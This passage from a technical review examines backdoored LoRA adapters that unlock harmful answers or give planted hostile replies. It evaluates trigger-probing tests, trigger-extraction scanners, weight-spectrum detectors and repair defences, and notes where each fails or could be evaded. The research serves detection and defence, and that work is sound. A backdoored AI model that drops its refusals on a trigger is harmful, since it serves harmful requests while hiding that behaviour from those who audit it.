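Lelle tested this directly on the prompt-sorting adapters, whose trigger was a citation of one technical standard. Lelle put 42 phrases, in ten categories, before hijacking attempts that the adapters should have flagged. The table gives most of the results for the adapter with the most backdoor training.

| Phrase before the hijacking attempt | Attempts that passed as harmless |
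|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| The trigger with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 100% |
| Another standard from the same series, with a section number | 96% |
| A standard from the same series, without a section number | 90% |
| Another organisation's standard, with a section number | 17% |
| A law or regulation | 5% |
| A random rare phrase | 3% |
| A claim of authority | 1% |

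The adapter had learned to respond to the name of the series, not to official-looking citations in general, so a tester who tried citations from other organisations would have seen a much weaker effect. Even letting through 17% of attempts is suspicious, though, because a clean adapter let through none in that category.

As the exact trigger became more reliable, other standards from the series also set off the backdoor more often. In an adapter with less backdoor training, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and the other standards 26%. With slightly more training, the figures were 100% and 92%. If this holds for other backdoors, an attacker who makes a trigger more dependable also makes it easier to find. However, each pair of figures comes from a single adapter.

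In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested fragments of the trigger instead of substitutes for it. They trained models to give one fixed, hostile reply whenever a made-up five-token string appeared. They drew tokens from that string at random and counted how often these fragments triggered the reply. In a very small Gemma model, a single token did so about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded often, especially to fragments of three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. The team found no clear link between sensitivity to fragments and model size or fine-tuning method.

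A tester could use brute force to find a switch that responds to one token, by trying every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary in front of a harmful request. This takes many prompts but is feasible on a machine that already runs the model.

The results in *LoRATK* are less encouraging for testers. Liu and colleagues tried incomplete triggers on backdoored adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same base model that responded readily in the Microsoft tests. Incomplete triggers produced insults in 4.2% of cases and needless refusals in 3.6%. The difference may arise because pieces of the *LoRATK* phrases are mostly common words that also appear in ordinary text, while any piece of a made-up string is distinctive.

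The *LoRATK* rates don't cover jailbreaking, and a jailbreak trigger may not be equally precise, because jailbreaking survived merging far better than the other two behaviours did. Even low rates give an attacker little protection against repeated tests. If each request with a fragment independently had a 4.2% chance of setting off the behaviour, 100 such requests would have about a 99% chance of setting it off at least once, so the tester's main difficulty is coming up with the fragment.

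The evidence on refusals is mixed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that when backdoored models were given harmful requests, the trigger's position hardly mattered and other words could replace it. This would make a switch fairly easy to find, as long as the model still refuses when the tester adds nothing, because otherwise every added word will seem to work.

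The jailbreak backdoor that Souly and colleagues examined was much more precise, but a lookalike phrase still raised compliance from zero to 7%. A tester who happened to put that phrase before 60 harmful requests would expect the model to answer about four of them.

### A test built from probe phrases

Lelle turned these results into a test that needs no knowledge of the trigger. The tester chooses a set of probe phrases, puts each one before the same group of test prompts, and records how often the bad behaviour appears. For a jailbreak switch, the prompts would be harmful requests and the bad behaviour would be answering them. If r is the rate for one phrase, the test uses two numbers:

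- The mean rate is the average of r over all the phrases.
- The outlier gap is the highest r minus the mean rate.

Suppose that one phrase out of 20 unlocks 90% of harmful requests and the other 19 unlock 3% each. The mean rate is about 7%, but the outlier gap is 83 points. If ten of the phrases unlock 90% each, the gap falls to about 44 points and the mean rises to 47%. The gap is therefore better for finding a narrow trigger, while the mean is better when many phrases activate it. An openly uncensored model would have a high mean and almost no gap.

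Lelle tried this with three sets of phrases on 34 adapters for a small Qwen model, 30 of which were backdoored. Set A had 21 phrases, including the trigger and five other standards from its series. Set B left out the trigger. Set C also left out the five related standards, to imitate a tester with no idea what the trigger looks like.

| Probe set | Phrases | Caught by outlier gap | Caught by mean rate |
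|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the trigger | 21 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| B, without the trigger | 20 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| C, without any related standard | 15 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The result for set B is the important one. The tester didn't need the trigger, only a phrase from the same neighbourhood.

Set C also did well, and every adapter it missed had a weak backdoor, of a kind whose trigger worked on average between a third and a little over half of the time. Going by the misses Lelle lists, a tester who flagged an adapter when either number was high would have caught 27 of the 30. But set C was less blind than it sounds, because nearly all of its success came from citations of other organisations' standards, which were the right kind of phrase. The random phrases and claims of authority contributed almost nothing.

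Without that luck, the outlier gap failed completely on a second trigger. Lelle trained more adapters with this trigger, which was longer and made of common English words, and it worked 79% of the time on average. Slightly reworded versions still activated the backdoor, but no other category of phrase did.

The test flagged no clean adapters, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because there were only four and Lelle set the cutoffs just high enough to pass them all. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than the other four on a given measure, and the test would then flag it. The outlier-gap cutoff was very low, at 2.5 points. A cutoff of 10 points would leave more room for harmless variation and still catch about 80% of the backdoored adapters with set B.

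The same cutoffs worked on other models. On a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the one clean adapter had a gap of 1.6 points, and the six backdoored ones had gaps between 38 and 85 points. The test also worked on a few adapters for the small Llama model, but partly by accident, because some probe phrases, including a random one meant as a control, began with the same word as the trigger.

None of these adapters was for a chat model that refuses harmful requests, and the cutoffs would probably not carry over to one. Clean versions of Lelle's adapters almost never made the relevant mistake, but a chat model might answer a quarter of harmful requests with no trigger, as one did in the tests by Obidov and colleagues. If a tester then tried 20 phrases with 60 requests each, chance could put the highest phrase's answer rate about 10 percentage points above the average, even in a clean adapter.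 The tester also has to run the same phrases on the base model, to rule out those that work as ordinary jailbreak prompts without the adapter.

The method should work here too. If one of the phrases is close to the trigger, a switch that raises compliance from 3% to 88% would produce a gap far too large to be due to chance. No list can guarantee a phrase that close, which is the main reason to check the adapter's weights instead.

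### Do the replies themselves look different?

A tester could also give up on finding the trigger and look for some general oddity in what the model writes. Liu and colleagues tried this with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The average perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 7.88 with clean commonsense adapters and 8.16 with a backdoor merged in, a rise of 3.6%.

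A shift that small isn't enough to identify an individual answer as suspicious, because ordinary answers differ from one another by much more. If perplexity had a standard deviation of 2 across answers, for example, a filter with its cutoff halfway between the two averages would flag 53% of the backdoored model's answers and 47% of the clean model's, barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues also conclude that any usable cutoff would flag far too many harmless answers.

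In principle, averaging over 1,000 answers from each model would show the difference clearly, assuming the same invented spread. But someone who downloads an adapter has no clean copy to compare it with, and harmless changes to an adapter can also shift perplexity.

### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid having to guess the trigger by extracting candidates from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce the examples used to plant the backdoor, which contain the trigger, more readily than clean examples. The scanner works in four steps.

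1. It gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message, with no message after them, and lets the model continue. The model then tends to write the sort of message it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, to get varied text.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It keeps the fragments from the largest group.
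3. It cuts those fragments into short sequences of tokens, puts each sequence before a few ordinary questions, and scores how strongly the model reacts. The ten most suspicious sequences go on to the last step.
4. It puts each of the ten before a larger set of questions and checks whether the model's behaviour really changes.

The score in the third step combines three signals:

score = a × attention + b × randomness + c × log-likelihood of the normal reply

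A lower score is more suspicious. The constants a, b and c set how much each signal counts.

Attention here means the weight that the question's tokens give to the candidate phrase. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the question's tokens give them little weight. A chart of attention weights shows this as two separate triangles, and the model seems to process the trigger almost independently of the question.

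Randomness here means the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces one fixed reply causes this kind of drop, because one token gets nearly all the probability at each step.

The last term measures how likely the model's normal reply is when the candidate phrase comes before the question. A real trigger makes that reply very unlikely.

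The final check depends on the behaviour the scanner is looking for. For a fixed reply, the scanner measures how similar a phrase makes the answers to unrelated questions. If a phrase makes a model answer questions about geography and arithmetic with the same sentence, it is almost certainly a trigger. For insecure code, the scanner runs a standard program that looks for security flaws, and flags the model if a phrase at least doubles the share of flawed code.

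### What the scanner caught

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 had a fixed hostile reply and six wrote insecure code.

| Models | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Fixed reply, all | 36 of 41 |
| Fixed reply, trained with LoRA or QLoRA | 20 of 24 |
| Fixed reply, trained in full | 16 of 17 |
| Insecure code, trained in full | 5 of 6 |
| Clean | 0 of 13 |

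The scanner has therefore been tested on adapters, and it did well. Its detection rate was lower for adapters than for fully trained models (83% against 94%), but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance.

A tester can show that something is wrong without finding the attacker's exact phrase, because backdoors can respond to inexact triggers. In two of the Llama models trained with adapters, the phrase the scanner recovered shared little more than one character with the true trigger, yet it set off the hostile reply every time.

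All five misses came from the second and third steps. In two models, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments the scanner kept. In the other three, pieces of the planted reply scored as more suspicious than the trigger. Two of those pieces contained the hostile sentence in full, so a person reading the list would probably have noticed it, even though the automatic check passed the model.

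A result of 0 false alarms out of 13 is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 23%. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the cutoff because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers very similar. The team reports results on clean models only for the fixed-reply check, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown. That gap matters because one of the five insecure-code detections rests on a scrap of program code that looks nothing like the trigger and might push a clean model towards flawed code too.

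False alarms are a bigger problem for someone scanning a whole model hub than for someone checking one adapter, where a false alarm wastes some time. Hugging Face had 3.27 million public model repositories when Düzgün scanned it, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag more than 32,000 of them. If backdoors are as rare as they seem to be, nearly every flagged model would have no backdoor.

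Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their Microsoft scanner with two earlier ones. On the 12 Llama models with a fixed reply, it caught 83%, while the others caught about 77% and 42%. The 77% figure does not match a whole number of models out of 12, so the narrow lead over that scanner shouldn't count for much. A more useful advantage is that the Microsoft scanner can be run without knowing the planted reply.

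The scanner needs some idea of what kind of behaviour to look for, however. The team used different scoring constants and a different final check for fixed replies than for insecure code. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends it as one layer of defence among several. It also needs the model's files, which isn't a problem for someone testing a downloaded adapter.

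### Would the scanner find a jailbreak switch?

The team did not test any backdoor that removes refusals, and the published version would probably miss one. It puts candidate phrases in front of harmless questions, such as what the capital of France is. A jailbreak switch has no visible effect on these questions because the model would have answered them anyway. The answers would not become more alike, and the normal reply would stay about as likely as before.

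The obvious fix is to use harmful requests and count refusals in the last step. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could add checks for other behaviours, and a refusal check would be simple to write. The randomness signal would still be a problem, because refusals tend to be formulaic while an answer to a harmful request can take many forms. The trigger might therefore make the output more random instead of less. In the insecure-code models, where replies also varied, the drop in randomness and the attention pattern were both weaker than with a fixed reply. Of the models tested, these are the closest to a jailbreak, and none of them used an adapter.

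The first two steps look more promising. Training a jailbreak switch usually means putting the same trigger in front of many different harmful requests, so the trigger should be among the most repeated text in the training data. A medical adapter that keeps producing requests for weapons followed by willing answers deserves suspicion even if no one finds the trigger. The tester can also run the first step on the base model, which the scanner does not do, and ignore any text that both models produce.

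This works much less well when the trigger is a subject or style instead of a fixed phrase, because no single piece of text recurs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by prompts that show an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 passages the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about one of the books, which would not have triggered the backdoor. A search for recurring fragments needs more than one example. The paper's scoring method ranked this passage second of the 512, but the passages ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

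Someone looking for a jailbreak switch has an advantage over Microsoft's scanner because they know which behaviour they are looking for. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues also started with a known behaviour. They searched for a change to the model's internal activations that would produce the behaviour without any trigger, then tried to infer from that change what the trigger was about. This worked for simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Jailbreak switches could be even harder to find this way, because pushing the activations away from the refusal direction makes even a clean model comply. The search might therefore find that push in every model, with or without a switch, and reveal nothing about the trigger.

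## Can the switch be seen in the adapter's weights?

Testers who inspect the weights don't need to search for a trigger, and an adapter is easier to inspect than a whole model. A downloaded model has billions of weights, and the tester often has no clean copy to compare it with. For an adapter, the product BA is the difference between the model's weights with the adapter and without it, so any backdoor in the adapter must be in BA.

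BA also contains everything else the adapter learned and traces of the random values that training started from. A weight scan can work only if a backdoor changes BA in a way that benign training does not.

A tester who has the original base model can do the same inspection after someone has merged the adapter into it. Subtracting the base weights from the merged ones recovers BA, apart from rounding errors, although Lelle treats a merged adapter as beyond recovery.

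### Singular values

Scans usually work on the product BA, because comparing two adapters' A and B matrices directly would be misleading. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes both matrices but leaves BA, and therefore the model's behaviour, unchanged. Singular values are a standard way to summarise the product.

Take the small matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). It turns the input (1, 1) into (5, 5), which is five times as long, and leaves the input (1, −1) as it was. Every other input is a mixture of these two. The matrix therefore has two singular values, 5 and 1, one for each pattern. For a rank-16 adapter, the same idea gives

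BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₁₆u₁₆v₁₆ᵀ

Each term works like the detector and push in the toy model. It responds to the pattern v in the input and adds u to the output, with the singular value σ as its strength. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 singular values above zero, however large the matrix is.

The list of singular values, from largest to smallest, is the spectrum. The next table compares two invented spectra with the same total.

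| | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Largest value | 9 | 3 |
| Largest value as a share of the total | 75% | 25% |
| Frobenius norm | 9.17 | 6 |
| Entropy of the shares | 1.21 bits | 2 bits |

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, measures the overall size of the change. Entropy is low when one singular value dominates and high when the values are similar.

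In the concentrated case, most of the adapter's effect on the matrix goes through a single detector and push. A rule such as "when this phrase appears, write this sentence" might produce this kind of spectrum, while learning medicine might require many adjustments of similar strength. This is only a tendency, because a harmless adapter that sorts reviews into good and bad also learns something simple, and a backdoor with varied replies might not be simple.

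### A detector built from 20 numbers

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, turned this idea into a detector that never runs the model. It has five steps:

1. Take one layer of the model and compute BA for each of its four attention matrices, Q, K, V and O.
2. Find the singular values of each product.
3. Calculate five statistics for each product. Four are those in the table above. The fifth is kurtosis, which is high when a few entries in the matrix are far larger than the rest.
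4. Put the resulting 20 numbers on a common scale by subtracting the average for a set of reference adapters and dividing by the standard deviation. A value of 2 then means two standard deviations above average.
5. Combine the 20 numbers into one score with logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns from labelled examples how much weight each number deserves. Flag the adapter if the score is above a cutoff.

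The team made its own adapters, training the clean ones on public datasets for following instructions, answering questions, maths and programming. The backdoored ones made the model print text such as "HACKED" in response to a rare token or a particular phrase or pattern.

An earlier version of the paper used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, and added the four attention changes together instead of treating them separately. On a test set, its detector correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 backdoored ones. The paper reports a false positive rate under 2%, but one in 50 is exactly 2%, and with so few adapters the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

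The revised version covers Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and one of its analyses includes 2,104 adapters. The detector was 100% accurate on adapters held back for testing in all three model families.

The worked example in the earlier version contains an error. It describes an adapter whose largest singular value is 8.5 and makes up 92% of the sum of its singular values, so the sum would be about 9.2. But it also gives a Frobenius norm of 12.3, and that norm can never exceed the sum. The example may be only an illustration, and the error does not show that the accuracy figures are wrong.

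### Does the 100% result apply to jailbreak switches?

These backdoors made the model print a particular kind of text, which is about the simplest thing a trigger can do, and none of them removed refusals. Some of the signal in the weights came from that text. The team took the strongest output pattern in the O matrix of the Llama adapters and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. For clean adapters, the list had no token from the "HACKED" family. For the most heavily poisoned adapters, the first such token ranked about fifth on average.

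A jailbreak switch isn't trained to produce a fixed text. Its training might still create one strong pattern in the weights that points away from refusing, as in the toy model, but it also involves many different answers to many different requests. The Puertolas Merenciano experiments don't show which of these would affect the weights more.

In the most lightly poisoned adapters, the planted word was usually missing from the top 20, yet the detector still separated these adapters from the clean ones. It must have used some other difference, which may not have been due to the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not state what ordinary tasks the backdoored adapters learned. If those tasks differed from the clean adapters' tasks, the detector could have recognised the tasks instead of the backdoor.

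A fairer test would train adapters in pairs, with the same data and the same random start, and add planted examples to only one of each pair. It would also include harmless adapters with narrow rules, such as one that answers every question about opening hours with the same sentence. Testing on new triggers would also help, because the cutoff was set and tested on adapters with the same two triggers.

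The adapters were also unusual in changing only layer 21 of the model, whereas shared adapters commonly change every layer. The team chose that layer because backdoors were easy to separate there. They scored 0.79 on the team's combined measure of separability, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 in layer 9. A stranger's adapter may have its backdoor in any layer, or spread thinly over many.

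Another weakness is that the detector reads only the attention matrices. The adapters in this study changed nothing else, so the backdoor had to be there. When an adapter can also change the feed-forward layers, most of the backdoor's effect seems to come from them. An attention scan might still find traces, since backdoor training enlarged the attention changes in Lelle's adapters by 0.4% to 1.4%, compared with 1.9% to 2.9% for the feed-forward changes. But *LoRATK* included adapters with the backdoor only in the feed-forward layers, and an attention-only scan of one of these could return the same 20 numbers as a scan of a clean adapter. Adding the three feed-forward matrices would raise the count to 35 numbers per layer and require new reference adapters and a new test.

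### A cutoff for one model can fail on another

Lelle's May 2026 experiments with prompt-sorting adapters included a simpler scan that covers all 196 matrices the adapter changes. It divides each Frobenius norm by a factor that adjusts for matrix size, then measures how much the results vary across the matrices. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, all 30 backdoored adapters scored above all four clean ones. A statistic unrelated to the backdoors would produce this separation by chance about once in 46,000 tries. The scan also detected every adapter that either of Lelle's two behavioural measures had missed when the probe phrases were unrelated to the trigger.

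The same statistic failed on two other models. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B (4 clean, 30 backdoored) | Qwen 7B (4 clean, 19 backdoored) | Llama 1B (3 clean, 3 backdoored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in size across matrices | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
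| Average size, all matrices | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Average size, feed-forward only | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Entropy, feed-forward only | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. The best one caught only nine of the 19 backdoored adapters when set to flag no clean ones. This was mostly because of the random starting values. The backdoor shifted the main statistic by about four times the normal variation among clean adapters on the smaller Qwen model, but by only about a quarter of that variation on the larger one.

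The perfect scores on Llama are weak evidence. With three backdoored adapters and three clean ones, a meaningless statistic would rank all the backdoored ones highest one time in 20, and Lelle tried many statistics.

The adapter's rank also affects the main statistic. Lelle trained six more adapters at rank 8 and six at rank 32 for the small Qwen model. The statistic still separated the two groups at each rank, but at different levels. The last column of the next table shows the result of using the cutoff from rank 16. Scores are in units of 0.00001.

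| Rank | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | Flagged with the rank-16 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75 to 8.13 | 8.29 to 8.55 | none |
| 16 | 10.24 to 10.52 | 10.62 to 11.19 | all the backdoored adapters, no clean ones |
| 32 | 12.55 to 12.81 | 13.04 to 13.43 | every adapter, clean or backdoored |

A tester can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and choose a matching cutoff, but the other factors that affect the size of an update are harder to allow for. At rank 16, the highest clean score and the lowest backdoored score are only about 1% apart, and the clean adapters were all trained on the same task and data with the same settings. Public adapters differ in all three. Moving from rank 16 to rank 32 alone raised the clean scores by more than 20%, so a longer training run or a harder task could easily hide a 1% difference or create a false alarm.

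The backdoored adapters were also trained on extra examples whose labels contradicted the rest of the data, which might enlarge the weight update even without a trigger. Comparing them with adapters trained on the same number of mislabelled examples without a trigger would show how much of the signal is specific to backdoors.

Lelle concludes that a weight scan needs fresh calibration for every base model and may fail even then. This fits the comparison of 2,104 adapters in the revised Puertolas Merenciano paper, where the spectral statistics depended more on the model family than on whether the adapter had a backdoor. The team fits its detector separately for each family. The failure on the larger Qwen model is compatible with the team's perfect scores, because Lelle tested each statistic on its own, and 20 numbers together may reveal a difference that no single number shows. But the failure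 is a good reason not to assume that the perfect scores would carry over to ordinary adapters that change every layer.

### PEFTGuard, a learned detector

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to find the pattern. They built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, used 80% of it to develop their classifiers and kept the rest for testing. The network receives the full product BA for the adapter's attention matrices in every layer (Q and V in most experiments). For Llama-2-7B this means 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, more than a billion numbers, so the network's first stage compresses them.

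On that model, PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% for 11 combinations of task and attack. It stayed in the same range on seven base models, including one chat model. On instruction-following adapters, PEFTGuard scored 100%, while an older detector that sends test inputs through the model and examines its internal response scored 51%.

The design removes one of the doubts about the smaller study. For each task, Sun and colleagues drew the training data for clean and backdoored adapters from the same source, so recognising the task would not have been enough to tell them apart.

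The network also identified, with 100% accuracy, a group of backdoored adapters that included some whose trigger seldom worked. The network may therefore be detecting the effects of training on poisoned examples, whether or not the trigger works. This means a flagged adapter does not necessarily contain a working backdoor, though a cautious tester might still welcome the flag.

The planted behaviours were wrong labels, a fixed insult and toxic replies. Toxic replies are the closest to a jailbreak, but a jailbreak switch makes the model do what the user asked, and in this case the model ignored the request and produced toxic text the user hadn't asked for. Six of the seven base models were general text models, not chat models, so they had little refusal training for a switch to undo.

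PEFTGuard probably depends on the base model as much as Lelle's scan does. Sun and colleagues report that it works on kinds of attack, adapter methods and ranks it wasn't trained on, but they don't report the same for new base models. A network built for 64 matrices of one size would have to be modified to accept an adapter for a model of another shape. Someone would have to train a new classifier for each popular base model on a large set of labelled adapters, though others could then reuse it.

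An attacker who knows how a detector works can tailor an adapter to evade it, so accuracy on researchers' own backdoors may overstate the protection a detector provides. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not adapt, and leave adaptive attacks as an open question. Sun and colleagues report that PEFTGuard withstood five adaptive attacks.

### Using two tests together

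CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published on November 16, 2026, presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. CrowdStrike sells AI security products, and its summary gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of adapters tested, so the summary alone is not evidence that the approach works.

A buyer would need the error rates of each stage and the rule for combining them. Suppose one test catches 95% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, while a second catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%. If their errors are unrelated, the combined rates are:

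| Rule | Backdoored adapters caught | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only if both tests do | 85.5% | 0.5% |
| Flag if either test does | 99.5% | 14.5% |

The first rule suits a hosting site, which has to keep false alarms rare, and the second suits someone checking a single adapter.

Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent, because a weak backdoor tends to be harder to detect by any method. In Lelle's adapters for the small Qwen model, the weight score and one of the behavioural scores had a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Treating an adapter as backdoored if either test flagged it still caught all 30 backdoored adapters, with no false alarms among the four clean ones. On the larger Qwen model, the weight scan added nothing to the behavioural test.

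A weight scan can suggest that an adapter is unusual, but a tester cannot tell from its score whether the adapter contains a jailbreak switch or a backdoor that inserts a company's name. The tester still has to run the model to find out what the adapter does.

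## Can the switch be disabled without knowing the trigger?

A user who suspects an adapter can always disable the switch by deleting the adapter. The base model then behaves as it did before, with or without the trigger, and the user loses only the skill that the adapter added. To improve on deletion, a remedy should preserve most of that skill, bring the triggered compliance rate down to about the base model's level, and leave the untriggered rate no higher than before. Papers often report only the fall in the triggered rate, so a remedy that damages the model can look like a success.

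### General-purpose repairs

For the BackdoorLLM benchmark, Li and colleagues tried seven defences and report jailbreak results for six, all on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table compares these with results for needless refusal, where the backdoor makes the model refuse harmless requests. The figures show how often the trigger still worked, averaged over five kinds of backdoor.

| Defence | What it does | Needless refusal (%) | Jailbreaking (%) |
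|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| Fine-tuning | trains the model further on clean examples | 38.0 | 83.8 |
| Quantisation | stores the weights less precisely | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Pruning | sets the least important weights to zero | 27.2 | 85.7 |
| Decoding | changes how the model picks each token | 18.0 | 83.6 |
| CleanGen | replaces tokens that a clean reference model finds unlikely | 0.1 | 42.2 |
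| CROW | trains the model to process text more smoothly from layer to layer | 4.7 | 85.6 |

The jailbreak figure for "None", 84.2%, comes from the paper's attack results. The defence table gives 96.1%, but the five numbers behind that average are probably a copying error, because they are identical to the results for a different backdoor, which makes the model misjudge the tone of a text. Every defence seems to help a little when compared with 96.1%, but only CleanGen helps when compared with 84.2%. Li and colleagues also write that fine-tuning and CROW sometimes made jailbreaking worse, which is true only with the lower baseline.

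The seventh defence asked a language model to spot prompts containing a trigger. It struggled even with needless refusal.

These results do not include the untriggered rate. Obidov and colleagues measured both rates for most of the same defences, using jailbreak adapters from the same benchmark on five chat models. Each cell in the next table gives the triggered rate, then the untriggered rate, in whole percentages.

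| Defence | DeepSeek | Llama-3 | OpenChat | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 / 25 | 86 / 3 | 86 / 4 | 88 / 12 | 87 / 3 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 / 8 | 52 / 52 | 40 / 38 | 2 / 2 | 41 / 38 |
| Pruning | 87 / 48 | 91 / 51 | 85 / 19 | 83 / 24 | 66 / 13 |
| Quantisation | 85 / 27 | 85 / 4 | 86 / 5 | 88 / 10 | 82 / 5 |
| CROW | 86 / 24 | 86 / 3 | 86 / 4 | 88 / 12 | 87 / 3 |
| CleanGen | 79 / 20 | 85 / 3 | 86 / 5 | 93 / 52 | 84 / 5 |

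Fine-tuning nearly closed the compliance gap on all five models. DeepSeek and Vicuna went back to refusing harmful requests with or without the trigger. Llama-3 instead answered half of all harmful requests whether or not the trigger was there, so people who didn't know the trigger could now exploit the model too. Obidov and colleagues rank fine-tuning second among the defences they tested, with an average triggered rate of 9%, but that average includes two other planted behaviours. For jailbreaking alone, the average triggered rate is 29%, and the average untriggered rate rose from 9% to 28%.

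The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the training examples. When Huo and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored maths adapters on a few hundred clean maths problems, the triggered rate barely changed on any of their three models, because those problems did not train the models to stop responding to the trigger.

Pruning left the switch working and damaged ordinary refusals on every model. Quantisation and CROW had almost no effect. CleanGen halved the triggered rate on Llama-2 in one paper but hardly changed it in the other. It relies on a second, clean model for comparison, so a different choice of reference model might explain the disagreement.

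### Rejecting suspicious prompts with LoRAScan

Obidov and colleagues propose LoRAScan, which leaves the adapter unchanged and tries to detect a triggered prompt before the model answers. It monitors the adapter's down-projection, the step where matrix A reduces each token's representation to a few numbers. In the toy model, that step gave a small number for ordinary text and a large one for the trigger. LoRAScan checks for such a jump without knowing what A has learned to detect.

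For each matrix, let M be the size of the adapter's strongest response to any token in the prompt, and m its average response over all the tokens. The spike score is

M × log(1 + M/m)

The score is high when the response is both strong and confined to a few tokens, as these invented numbers show.

| Prompt | M | m | Spike score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Strong response to every token | 6 | 5 | 4.7 |
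| Strong response to one or two tokens | 6 | 1.25 | 10.5 |

The scan needs about 12 seconds of preparation and then adds roughly 30 milliseconds per prompt:

1. Run 40 ordinary prompts through the model and calculate the spike score at every matrix the adapter changes.
2. Keep the 5% of matrices whose scores vary least, since a jump is easiest to see where ordinary text causes little movement.
3. For each new prompt, work out how many standard deviations each of these scores lies above its usual level, and average the results.
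4. Reject the prompt if the average exceeds a cutoff based on the 40 ordinary prompts.

LoRAScan's success depends heavily on which matrices it uses. Across jailbreaking and two other planted behaviours, it rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts with its selected matrices, 81% with every matrix, and 55% with a random 5% of them.

On DeepSeek, LoRAScan cut the triggered compliance rate from 85.86% to zero and left the untriggered rate at 24.65%. On the other four models, it cut the triggered rate to between 0.4% and 4.4%, and no untriggered rate moved by more than about one point. DeepSeek's untriggered rate stayed high because the scan only blocks prompts and can't add refusals that a model never had or repair those that the adapter has damaged.

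The backdoor also remains intact, so a triggered prompt that gets past the scan usually works. On OpenChat, the rates imply that 25 of 495 triggered requests got through, and the model answered 22 of them.

The next table compares LoRAScan with three other detectors on the jailbreak adapters. Each range covers the five models.

| Detector | What it looks for | Triggered requests rejected | Untriggered requests rejected |
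|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | spikes in the adapter | 95–100% | 0.2–2.6% |
| BEAT | prompts that change how the model responds to a separate harmful request | 3–94% | 0.2–1.4% |
| ONION | words that don't fit the sentence | 67% | 2% |
| ConfGuard | long runs of unusually confident output | 9–39% | 40–64% |

BEAT is the most natural defence against a jailbreak switch. It adds the user's prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, then checks whether the refusal disappears, as it should if the prompt contains the trigger. BEAT caught 94% of triggered requests on Llama-2 but only 3% on DeepSeek and 4% on OpenChat. ConfGuard rejected more requests without the trigger than with it. It was probably reacting to the refusals it is supposed to protect, because they are formulaic and a model writes them with great confidence.

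The untriggered requests in the jailbreak test appear to be harmful, so few users would mind if LoRAScan rejected them. The other two planted behaviours are a better test of false rejections because their untriggered prompts were harmless. LoRAScan rejected 4% of those prompts on average and as many as 7.3% on one model. Its cutoff would reject only about 0.1% if the scores were normally distributed. Forty prompts may be too few to set such an extreme cutoff reliably.

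The comparison does not measure the effect on useful skills. All 75 adapters came from a benchmark of backdoors, so the tests don't show how often the scan rejects prompts for a clean adapter or how well it works on one trained for a speciality. A medical adapter's detectors should respond strongly to medical terms, and a cutoff based on general prompts might treat the name of a rare disease as a trigger. An operator could reduce that risk by adding prompts from the adapter's field to the 40. Obidov and colleagues also did not test adapters designed to evade the scan, though they acknowledge the possibility.

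### Steering the model back towards refusal

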